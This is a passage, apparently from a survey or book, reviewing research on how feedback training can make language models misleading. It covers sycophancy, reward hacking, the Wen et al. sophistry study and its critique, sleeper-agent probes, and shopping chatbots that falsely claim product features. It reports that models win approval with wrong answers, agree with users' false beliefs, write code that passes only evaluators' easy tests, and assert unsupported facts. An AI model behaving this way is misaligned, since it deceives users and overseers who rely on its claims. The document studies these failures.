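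A developer who knew exactly what the evaluator believed on seeing each log could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four small cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen badly, and it led to the best policy in three. In the fourth, the assistant still suppressed errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the evaluator's comparisons couldn't show a preference between the two behaviors. Real developers would also have to find out what their evaluators believe, which the simulation took as given. The blog post about the paper, also titled *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describes the robot hand as an example of the same problem, since the evaluator saw the scene from only one angle.

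### Agreement as a feature that evaluators reward

Even an evaluator who can see the whole answer may respond to features that have little to do with its correctness. The best-studied of these is agreement with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 human comparisons Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, then fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from those labels. Its predictions were correct for about 71% of new pairs, roughly matching the accuracy of a large reward model trained on the same data.

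With other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also helped. This left open which answer people would choose when truthfulness and the user's beliefs conflicted.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They compared persuasive answers that agreed with the user to answers that corrected the user. The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer won 45% of the time. Human annotators,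 working without internet access, also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The annotators were not the users who held the false beliefs, so flattery can't be the only reason they sometimes preferred the agreeing answer.

This was a severe test, because the researchers used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts at each agreeing answer. It shows how a reward model can fail under such heavy selection more than how often ordinary answers exploit it. Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the reward model to pick the best of several answers from another model reduced two of the three kinds measured. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so the reward can't have caused all of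 it.

### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira and colleagues later worked out when a reward of this kind makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $q$ be the probability that the model agrees with it before reinforcement learning. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the old probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As before, $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the old model. If $M_1$ is the average multiplier for the model's agreeing answers and $M_0$ the average for its correcting ones, the new probability of agreeing is

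$$q' = \frac{q\,M_1}{q\,M_1 + (1-q)\,M_0}$$

Agreement with the false belief increases exactly when $M_1$ is greater than $M_0$, but there is little for training to amplify if the model almost never agreed beforehand. If $M_1$ is twice $M_0$, a model that agreed 20% of the time agrees about 33% of the time after training, while one that agreed 1% of the time rises only to about 2%.

When the penalty is strong and the model changes only slightly, agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. When the penalty is weaker, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise $M_1$ above $M_0$ even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

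Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average scores to the raters. For each pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over all pairings. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing answers get a higher average score exactly when this average is positive. It can be negative even if raters favour agreement in most pairings. Suppose that raters favour the agreeing answer with probability 60% in nine pairings out of ten, and favour the correction with probability 99% in the tenth. The average is then slightly negative because the strong preference in the tenth pairing outweighs the weaker preferences in the other nine.

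These results assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions, so the researchers also tested public reward models. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic as the number of candidates grew. On the remaining prompts, where corrections scored higher, it made the model less sycophantic. This supports the predicted direction of change. However, the researchers had instructed a model to agree or to correct, so the answers they scored may differ from those it would have given without that instruction.

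More recently, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after post-training in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, testing 13 versions of openly available models from five families. Giving up a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every post-trained version. Post-training includes demonstrations as well as feedback, so this result alone doesn't show that the reward caused the change. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the post-trained versions abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A model's initial confidence may therefore offer less protection than the formula seems to suggest, since $q$ depends on how the model responds to the user's stated belief.

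More sycophancy doesn't necessarily raise the false-positive rate, because a model may give in to a user's objection without making its new answer more convincing to anyone else. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, research on sycophancy has generally not measured how people perceive the answers.

### Choices that raters don't recognise

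All these accounts treat a rater's choice as evidence of a preference the rater holds. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, questioned this with a technique from psychology. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then had to justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never noticed one. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. One participant, comparing explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, defended the answer they had rejected as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

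The result has limited bearing on training data, because each swap came after the participant had chosen, and an ordinary annotation system would have recorded the original choice. The justification page also showed only one answer, so participants had to rely on memory to notice the swap. The experiment still shows that a fluent justification is poor evidence of a considered judgment. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is a more direct sign that the labels are unreliable.

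Replacing people with AI judges didn't remove the problem. Wu calmly but wrongly told fifteen language models that they had preferred the other answer, and nine of them almost always corrected the mistake. But when Wu reported their choice correctly and explicitly pressured them to change it, the typical model gave way about 91% of the time.

Wu also trained reward models on data in which a known share of the labels had been reversed at random. Halving the average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers took 16% reversed labels in a small model and 33% in a larger one. But with 10% of labels reversed, the usual check, how often the reward model picks the answer that people preferred, fell by less than one percentage point.

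With half the labels reversed, the data contained no information about which answer was better. The reward model trained on it gave scores that followed length more closely than before, with the correlation rising from 0.16 to 0.39. Choosing its highest-scoring answer from up to 64 candidates gave no real improvement over choosing at random, as judged by a reward model trained on the intact labels. But the scores from the model trained on reversed labels still rose with every increase in the number of candidates, so a developer watching them would have seen steady progress.

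### Would an alert evaluator catch on?

Features such as citations persuade evaluators because they usually accompany correct answers, and a sensible evaluator should stop trusting them when they no longer do. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and that 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones cite a source. An answer with a citation then has a two-thirds chance of being right. If training teaches the model to cite sources in 80% of its wrong answers too, that chance drops to one half, the same as for any other answer. An evaluator who noticed this would ignore citations, and the model would no longer earn any reward by adding them.

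Lang and colleagues show mathematically that this objection holds in an ideal case, which they describe as unrealistic. If evaluators knew exactly how the assistant behaves and drew every correct inference from that knowledge, they would value its behaviour accurately on average, even without observing anything it did.

A fixed reward model keeps rewarding citations however the assistant's answers change, because it was trained on comparisons made when citations still indicated truth. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting new comparisons during training, and reported that this stopped the learner from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. But new comparisons help only if people judge the new behaviour correctly. An evaluator watching the robot hand from the same camera angle would make the same mistake again, and the updated reward model would learn it.

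Raters who spend a few seconds on each comparison and never hear about their mistakes can't discover that citations have stopped indicating truth, because they would need to know which of the answers they accepted were wrong. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater chose at random. That assumption covers occasional slips, which favour no particular behaviour, but not the kind of mistake that training can exploit, which raters make every time they see a certain kind of answer.

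Discounting a misleading feature isn't enough either if the evaluator has nothing else to go on. Once she can learn nothing from citations, she may accept right and wrong answers equally often. In the identity, $t$ then equals $f$, and greater accuracy doesn't increase approval. She needs other evidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. OpenAI supplied such evidence for the robot hand by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

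## Experiments with human evaluators in question answering and programming

A reward model's score can rise without people finding the answers more convincing, so only an experiment with people can show whether feedback training makes wrong answers more convincing to them. Wen and colleagues presented the best-known experiment of this kind, which produced the answer about Park's disguise, at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. They had people judge answers from models before and after reinforcement learning, then compared those judgments with the known correct answers. Another team later found serious problems in the training code, and the two groups disagreed about how much of the result still held.

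### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Each question came with four options, but Wen and colleagues had the model choose between only the right one and the most popular wrong one. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with about 34 tests each. A program had to pass all the tests for its problem.

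Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Llama 2 answered the questions after fine-tuning on 531 demonstrations, and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs after fine-tuning on 2,148. Reinforcement learning then used 8,525 questions and 2,165 programming problems.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, each time with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model was trained to imitate how people in an earlier experiment, working without a time limit, judged answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. The general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users, few of which probably involved anything like a QuALITY passage.

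For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated how evaluators check programs. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The rule therefore gave a program full reward if it passed the two simplest APPS tests, meaning the two that the most programs from the untrained model could pass. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63). The full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts.

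Thirty-five native English speakers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork judged the answers about passages. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten university students with Python experience judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had initially hired 45 people for question answering and 20 for programming, but dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. The remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than a typical group of paid annotators.

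Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on tests they had written. They didn't know which version of the model had produced the output, and nobody judged the same question twice. Each evaluator rated the chance that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so an unsure rating of 50% counted as rejection.

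### What the evaluators accepted

Approval rose in all three settings, and so did the evaluators' mistakes:

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

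Correctness hardly improved in any of the experiments. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4 points. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on instability in reinforcement learning, calls this contrast a "performance illusion".

The false-positive rates cover only questions that both versions of a model got wrong. Without this restriction, the rate could change just because the two versions failed on different questions. For example, if training had taught a model to solve the easy problems, its remaining mistakes would be on hard ones, where people find them harder to spot. The table therefore doesn't give the false-positive rate for everything either version got wrong. Of the 250 questions in each setting, Wen and colleagues chose 200 on which both versions were right or both were wrong. They balanced the two groups, so each false-positive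 rate is based on about a hundred questions.

After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time about a choice between two options, which is worse than chance. About half of the model's answers were wrong, so by the approval identity a 24-point rise in the false-positive rate should have added about 12 points to approval, but approval rose by only 6. If the sampled questions were typical, evaluators must also have accepted fewer right answers than before, so the training had not made the model's arguments more convincing in general.

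A few gullible evaluators can't account for these results, because error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The average increases were statistically significant, though only barely in programming (p = 0.049), as one might expect with ten evaluators. The evaluators didn't try less hard with answers written after training. They used the full three minutes on questions answered by either version of the model. In programming, they spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and used slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

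Evaluators also became more confident in some of their mistakes. In question answering, they more often gave wrong answers a confidence rating of 100%. In programming, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75%, perhaps because the students knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

Wen and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as probabilities, because their payment rule discouraged people from admitting doubt. A programming evaluator earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. A verdict given with 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" earned $2. If a verdict had probability $p$ of being correct, the expected payment was $1 + 8p$ dollars for claiming certainty and $2 + 2p$ for claiming 75%. Claiming certainty therefore paid more than claiming 75% whenever $p$ was above one sixth,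 so anyone whose verdict was more likely right than wrong earned the most, on average, by claiming to be certain. The approval and false-positive rates are less affected, since they depend only on which side of 50% a rating fell.

A comparison run suggests that the reward caused the change. Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, so their reinforcement learning could improve a model when correctness was rewarded. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than in the main experiments. In question answering, this model was rewarded for choosing the right option, not for its argument. Evaluators often found its arguments so weak that they chose "unsure", so it could win less approval than a model that was right less often but argued better.

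### How the wrong answers won approval

Wen and colleagues also read the answers alongside the evaluators' comments. Before reinforcement learning, the question-answering model sometimes invented irrelevant or nonsensical evidence, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, its invented evidence supported the option it chose, and its arguments were consistent but contained subtler reasoning errors. Some answers used real passages selected to favour the wrong option. These could persuade even an evaluator who looked them up.

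Training made some of the model's wrong programs harder to catch with the few tests evaluators usually ran. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. After training, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, though the model had never seen those tests. In one case, the program written after training passed the evaluator's tests and the one written before failed them, even though the later program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%.

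The later programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which split a program into named parts, and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied more on tests than on following the logic. And they contained fewer of the common mistakes that experienced programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list, so evaluators lost a clue that had helped them notice that something was wrong.

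Except for the measurements of complexity and helper functions, these comparisons come from selected examples. They describe how some answers misled people but don't establish how much each feature contributed to the rise in false positives.

### Intended and unintended sophistry

Wen and colleagues call what they found unintended sophistry, or U-Sophistry, because nobody set out to make the models misleading. They contrast it with intended sophistry, or I-Sophistry, which researchers induce to study it. A researcher might instruct a model to deceive people, fine-tune it on malicious examples or design a reward that encourages cheating. For example, Sharma and colleagues told the model to deceive people in the part of their sycophancy study with human subjects, though their main experiments used ordinary prompts.

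The difference matters for methods of catching misleading models, which researchers usually test on models they have made misleading themselves. One method is a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model's network while it processes text. An earlier team tested a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model fine-tuned to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared in its instructions. They recorded the model's internal activity on two short texts, one in which an assistant answered "yes" when asked whether it was a helpful AI and one in which it answered "no", and built the probe from the difference between the recordings. Given one flawed program and one sound one, the probe would rank the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

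Wen and colleagues replaced the simple detector with a small neural network, searched over many settings and kept the best result. The improved detector still worked on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on their own programming model. They conclude that a detector that works on models deliberately trained to mislead may not work on models that become misleading in ordinary training.

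That conclusion is sound, but the probe could have failed for at least two reasons. The trained model may have represented its errors in a form that this probe couldn't detect, or it may have had no internal sign of error. A sleeper agent writes flawed code in response to a trigger, so its network must somehow distinguish the cases where it does so. A small model attempting a hard problem may not distinguish its wrong programs from its right ones. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct, and the two have different implications for whether such a model could be said to aim at being believed.

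### The missing stories

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), published in the ICLR 2026 blog track, disputes the claim that the work studied ordinary training. The three researchers ran the original code because they wanted to extend the study to feedback from AI judges. At first they reproduced the training result with the general reward model, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A for some models and B for others. The model that Wen and colleagues released from before reinforcement learning already chose B for 88.5% of questions. A model that always picks the same letter gets about half of a balanced set of two-option questions right, whatever the questions are.

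Reading might not have helped because the code cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 could take in 4,096. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough to answer the question. For about 86–88% of the questions, it judged that the text did not. GPT-4o chose the right option more than nine times out of ten when it had the whole story, so its judgment deserves some trust. However, the standard was strict, because the shortened text had to settle the answer unambiguously, and a hint that made one option more likely would not have counted.

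The reward models had even less information, because they saw the question, the options and the model's argument but none of the story. They could detect that an argument contradicted itself or failed to support its conclusion, but they couldn't determine whether a quotation was real or which option the story supported. The model being trained therefore had little chance of becoming more accurate, and its reward models could hardly have detected an improvement, so almost the only way left to get more reward was to argue better.

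Chandna and colleagues consider these major bugs that a developer would try hard to avoid, and they complain that the paper never mentions them. That complaint is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them. But the table also omits the story from the answering model's inputs, even though the code gave that model a shortened version. A reader could easily have assumed that both models received the story, and the paper doesn't mention the truncation.

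The run that rewarded true correctness complicates the criticism a little, because the question-answering model became more accurate in it. The model was presumably reading the same shortened stories, so it could still learn something. It may have learned from the minority of questions it could answer, or from clues in the wording of the options. A reward model without the story would have had trouble rewarding either kind of improvement.

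### A rerun with the whole story

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model after making three changes:

1. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters and room for much longer texts.
2. They gave the full story to both the answering model and the reward model.
3. They had the model reason before choosing an option, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. The new instructions distinguished quotations that matched the story word for word from those that did not.

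With all three changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. The reward rose too, and the model chose A and B fairly evenly.

To test what the story had contributed, Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation that kept the newer model and the new instructions but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the large improvement had evidently depended on the full story.

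Accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even with the original restrictions back in place. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking here as reward rising while accuracy falls, so by their definition the hacking had already disappeared. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have removed it, and they didn't test the two separately. This undercuts their claim elsewhere in the article that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. They recognise that the ablation leaves the cause uncertain, and argue that either explanation makes the original result look fragile. A finding that disappears with a slightly newer model or more sensible instructions may not apply to many other systems.

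Their definition also leaves out part of what Wen and colleagues were studying. A model whose accuracy stays at 50% while its wrong answers become more convincing is not hacking the reward by this definition, but it would show exactly the pattern in the original table. The successful rerun shows that training can improve correctness when the information is available, but it still left 28% of answers wrong. Nobody measured how often people would accept those wrong answers, so finding out whether they became more persuasive would require a new study with human evaluators.

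Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They argue that a model would have to exploit its reward model before it could exploit people, so there is less reason to expect it to exploit people if it doesn't exploit the reward model. They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, which lacked the story too, though they saw no reason why it would avoid the same problem. Each run with full stories took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and they had an academic budget.

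Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming training either, although they inspected its code. The problem description exceeded the limit about a third of the time, so the model sometimes had to write a program without seeing the whole task. Its output was limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense, hard-to-read code that misled evaluators. But the truncation was much less severe than in question answering, and Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the programming effect. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute this experiment as evidence of how strongly ordinary training on annotators' judgments produces that result.

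### The reply from Wen and colleagues

An earlier version of the critique, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, included a reply from the original researchers. They defended the truncation as common in popular reinforcement learning software, and wrote that the largest companies may be able to afford training on long texts but many others can't. The concern about cost is reasonable, but developers don't have to train a model on questions it can no longer answer just because their software can shorten texts. A developer with a limit of 482 tokens would more likely choose shorter passages.

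They replied that the reward models lacked the story by design, because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article. Earlier experiments on supervision had also withheld the text from judges, but Chandna and colleagues had pointed out that those judges had help, such as a tool that verified quotations or an opponent who argued for the other option. The comparison with hurried people is also loose, because a person with three minutes and the story can at least search for a quotation. But someone who asks a chatbot about a report to avoid reading it is in the same situation as the reward models, with the question and the answer but not the text.

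They also defended the word "unintended". They had not instructed the models to deceive anyone, fine-tuned them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They said the reward models' flaws were deliberate, but that human evaluators differed enough from the reward models for the effect on the evaluators to count as unintended. They added that intent is a matter of degree and that people could reasonably disagree about where to draw the line.

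The dispute over "unintended" mixes two questions, whether anyone wanted the models to mislead people and whether the training was ordinary. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the study belongs under intended sophistry, but if the missing text was a bug that nobody noticed, the resulting behaviour was unintended. They have shown, however, that the training was not ordinary. The reply concedes much of this by calling the work a model organism, meaning a system that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it. The original paper had claimed to study behaviour that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", but few readers would have guessed from this that the model was asked about stories it had mostly not seen.

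### How much of the result remains

The question-answering experiment still shows that training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people when neither the model nor its reward model has the information needed to be right. The problem goes beyond a faulty reward model, because the evaluators had the whole passage and a financial incentive to judge correctly, yet they accepted far more wrong answers after training than before. Nothing in the critique casts doubt on those verdicts. What the model learned from reward models that couldn't check its claims also worked on people who had the passage to check them against, at least when they had only three minutes.

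The effect is probably larger when the model has no chance to become more accurate, so the 24-point rise in false positives is not an estimate of what happens when a developer trains a model on tasks it can learn.

The programming result has held up better, but it comes from ten students and a handwritten reward with a weakness the researchers already knew their evaluators shared. A model rewarded for passing two easy tests will tend to produce programs that pass easy tests, and evaluators who write easy tests will tend to approve them. This is strong evidence that a model can exploit a weakness shared by the reward and the evaluators without anyone planning it. The experiment was not designed to measure how often reward models trained on real preferences share such weaknesses with the people who later check the answers.

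No published study appears to have repeated the human evaluation with the missing information restored. The closest later evidence is from a Google DeepMind experiment with an AI judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems. It mainly studies a possible remedy, in which a second player criticises each solution, but it also includes a version without the critic. In that version, a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and judged whether the final answer was right. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

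This judge saw the whole problem and the whole visible solution, but it was not very good at the mathematics and got only about two-thirds of the problems right when solving them itself. The model in training started out slightly less accurate than the judge and soon overtook it. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73%, then declined while its reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. A model rewarded for correct answers reached about 77%.

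Kenton and colleagues therefore found that reward rose while accuracy fell, in a setting without the faults that Chandna and colleagues had identified. This can happen even when the judge sees all the information, if it understands less than the model. Accuracy also improved before it fell, so the result of comparing a model before and after training may depend on when training stopped. But the judge was a program that never learned from its mistakes, and no people read the solutions, so the answers that fooled Flash Lite might not have fooled a mathematician or even a careful student.

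## When a model's claims come apart from what it takes to be true

The question-answering model that Wen and colleagues trained saw only part of each story, so when it invented evidence, it usually had no better information. A shop's chatbot, by contrast, can look up whether a product has a certain feature, while the customer has to rely on its answer. If feedback training leads such a chatbot to claim features that its own records rule out, ignorance can't explain the false claims.

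Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported an experiment of this kind in *Machine Bullshit*. They concluded that training had made their models indifferent to the truth, which is a stronger claim than saying that the models made more false statements.

### One question, four answers

Suppose a customer asks whether a $268 vacuum cleaner has a HEPA filter, a fine filter that people with allergies often need. The assistant has the shop's product record, which the customer can't see.

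If the record lists a HEPA filter by mistake and the assistant tells the customer there is one, the answer is false but is an honest error, because it matches what the assistant took to be true. If the record rules the filter out and the assistant says yes to make the customer believe there is one, the assistant is lying.

The record may not mention the type of filter. An assistant that says yes anyway, because customers like to hear yes, is bullshitting. This is true even if the vacuum cleaner does have the filter, because the assistant made the claim without regard to whether it was true.

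Finally, suppose the record shows that the product has no such filter, and the assistant replies that many people with allergies buy it. That may be true because the product is light and cheap, but the customer will probably conclude that it has the filter, though the assistant never said so. This is paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Comparing each statement with the speaker's beliefs would expose a lie but not paltering, because the palterer believes each statement. Detecting paltering requires considering what the customer will conclude.

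### Bullshit with and without a bullshitter

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) describes a speaker who pays no attention to whether his claims are true. A student who hasn't done the reading may talk this way in class. Frankfurt writes that such a speaker may not intend to deceive anyone about the facts, or even about his own beliefs, but that "what he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*). The student wants the class to think he is reporting what he knows.

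The definition therefore combines indifference to truth with an attempt to hide that indifference. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (2024) distinguished soft bullshit, which requires only the indifference, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do. One of Frankfurt's own examples suggests that this intention isn't always present. Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. She didn't know how such a dog feels, but she was hardly trying to convince him that she did.

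Hicks and colleagues argued that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its makers designed it to write text that looks like an attempt at the truth, and the program has no concern for truth. They thought it might also produce hard bullshit, but only if it has intentions, which its design might give it. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply on a Springer Nature community site, objects that Frankfurt's category doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent.

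This objection is strong against hard bullshit, which requires an intention. It doesn't apply to soft bullshit, but if a program counts as indifferent to the truth merely because it has no attitudes, then its correct answers are as much bullshit as its false ones. Training could not make the program more or less of a bullshitter, so the label would be useless for comparing a model before and after training.

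*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) locates the indifference to truth in the reward instead. DeVilling counts an assertion as bullshit when it depends on the impression it makes on an audience rather than on the evidence for it, even if there is no bullshitter. One example is a chatbot with no access to shipping data that tells a customer to expect a package in three to five business days. But DeVilling goes too far in claiming that truth has no influence on the reward in feedback training, since Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose truthful answers, other things being equal. The description fits better where evaluators cannot check what they are told.

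Liang and colleagues wanted to measure a model's indifference to truth. They call the model's internal representation of the facts its "effective belief" and the outcomes it prioritises its "effective intent". If effective belief can be estimated, the degree of indifference can be measured by how little the model's claims depend on it.

### The Bullshit Index

Their measure of this is the Bullshit Index:

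$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s} \times \sqrt{q \times (1-q)}$$

The model's belief in a statement is the probability it gives to the statement being true, and its claim is whether it affirms or denies the statement. Here $m_1$ is the model's average belief in the statements it affirms, $m_0$ is its average belief in those it denies, $s$ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it affirms. Together these give $r$, the point-biserial correlation between beliefs and claims, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one quantity takes only two values. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated.

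Suppose an assistant answers questions about ten vacuum cleaners. It gives five of them a 0.9 probability each of having the filter and the other five a 0.1 probability each, so $s$ is 0.4. Before training, it says that the first five and one of the others have the filter. Its average belief is about 0.77 for the six it affirms and 0.1 for the four it denies. The correlation is then (0.67 / 0.4) × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.82, and the index is 0.18. After training, it says that nine of the ten have the filter. Its average belief for those nine is 0.54, so the correlation falls to about 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67.

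The formula uses the absolute value of the correlation so that a consistent liar gets a low index. Someone who affirmed everything he disbelieved and denied everything he believed would have a correlation of −1 and an index of 0, which is reasonable because his claims depend entirely on his beliefs. But few liars do this. A salesman who tells the truth when it helps him and lies when it doesn't will say yes nearly every time, just like the assistant after training. He gets the same high index even if he knows exactly which of his claims are false, so the index can't distinguish selective lying from indifference. If he says yes to all ten questions, the correlation is undefined because there are no denials to compare with his affirmations.

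The index also doesn't measure how strongly a model states its claims. A model that flatly affirmed every statement it considered 60% likely, and denied every one it considered 40% likely, would score a perfect 0. DeVilling describes a similar problem. If a model is 70% confident in each of fifty answers and gets 35 right, its confidence matches its accuracy, but users who see fifty unqualified statements can't tell that they should doubt any of them.

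### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after feedback training. In each of 1,200 scenarios, a customer wants a product with a particular feature and has three options. The assistant sees the product information, and the customer has to ask about it. The researchers took the cheapest option and made three versions of its record, in which the feature was present, absent or not specified. The cheapest option is where an assistant has most to gain from saying yes, since a customer who finds the feature at the lowest price will be happiest. Another language model then classified what the assistant had claimed. For Llama-3-8b, the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows:

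| Feature in the product record | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The results for Llama-2-7b were similar, with false claims about absent features rising from 18.8% to 70.9%. Liang and colleagues also measured how closely the claims followed the records using Cramér's V, a statistic that is 0 when two classifications are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. Cramér's V fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The Bullshit Index, which compares the claims with the model's beliefs, rose by 0.285.

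They add that training increased false claims most when the record didn't specify whether a feature was present. This is true in percentage points, since false claims rose by 64 points for unspecified features and 56 for absent ones. But false claims about absent features became nearly six times as common, compared with four times for unspecified ones, so which increase is larger depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio.

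The feedback came from a language model, although Liang and colleagues describe the training as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The trained models came from an earlier paper by most of the same researchers, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, played the customer. It read conversations with the chatbots of two shops and chose the one whose service it judged more satisfactory. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 choices for training and 1,000 for validation.

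To test the AI customer as a substitute for people, the researchers had thirty participants judge each of ten scenarios. The AI customer's preference matched the majority's in all ten. This is encouraging, but a substitute that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still match all ten about one time in nine.

The setup may matter more than who the judge is. The AI customer knew its own requirement and had the two conversations, but it didn't have the product records. It chose before finding out whether it had bought the right thing, so a false yes looked as good as a true one. It was in a similar position to the reward models that never saw the story in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Here, though, the assistant had the facts. The setup is also realistic, since customers often rate a chat before the parcel arrives.

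### Did the models become indifferent?

The trained models do badly on the counterfactual test for telling an informer from a mere convincer. When the researchers changed the fact so that the feature was absent, Llama-3-8b still claimed it about two times in three. But it said yes 30 points less often when the feature was absent than when it was present, whereas a wholly indifferent speaker would say yes equally often in all three rows of the table. The facts still influenced its claims, though less than before.

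Liang and colleagues argue that the models became less committed to reporting the facts, not confused about them. To measure belief, they asked the model whether the product had the feature, told it to answer 1 for yes or 2 for no, and recorded the probability it gave to the first token of its reply. After training, the model claimed features much more often even where this probability was low.

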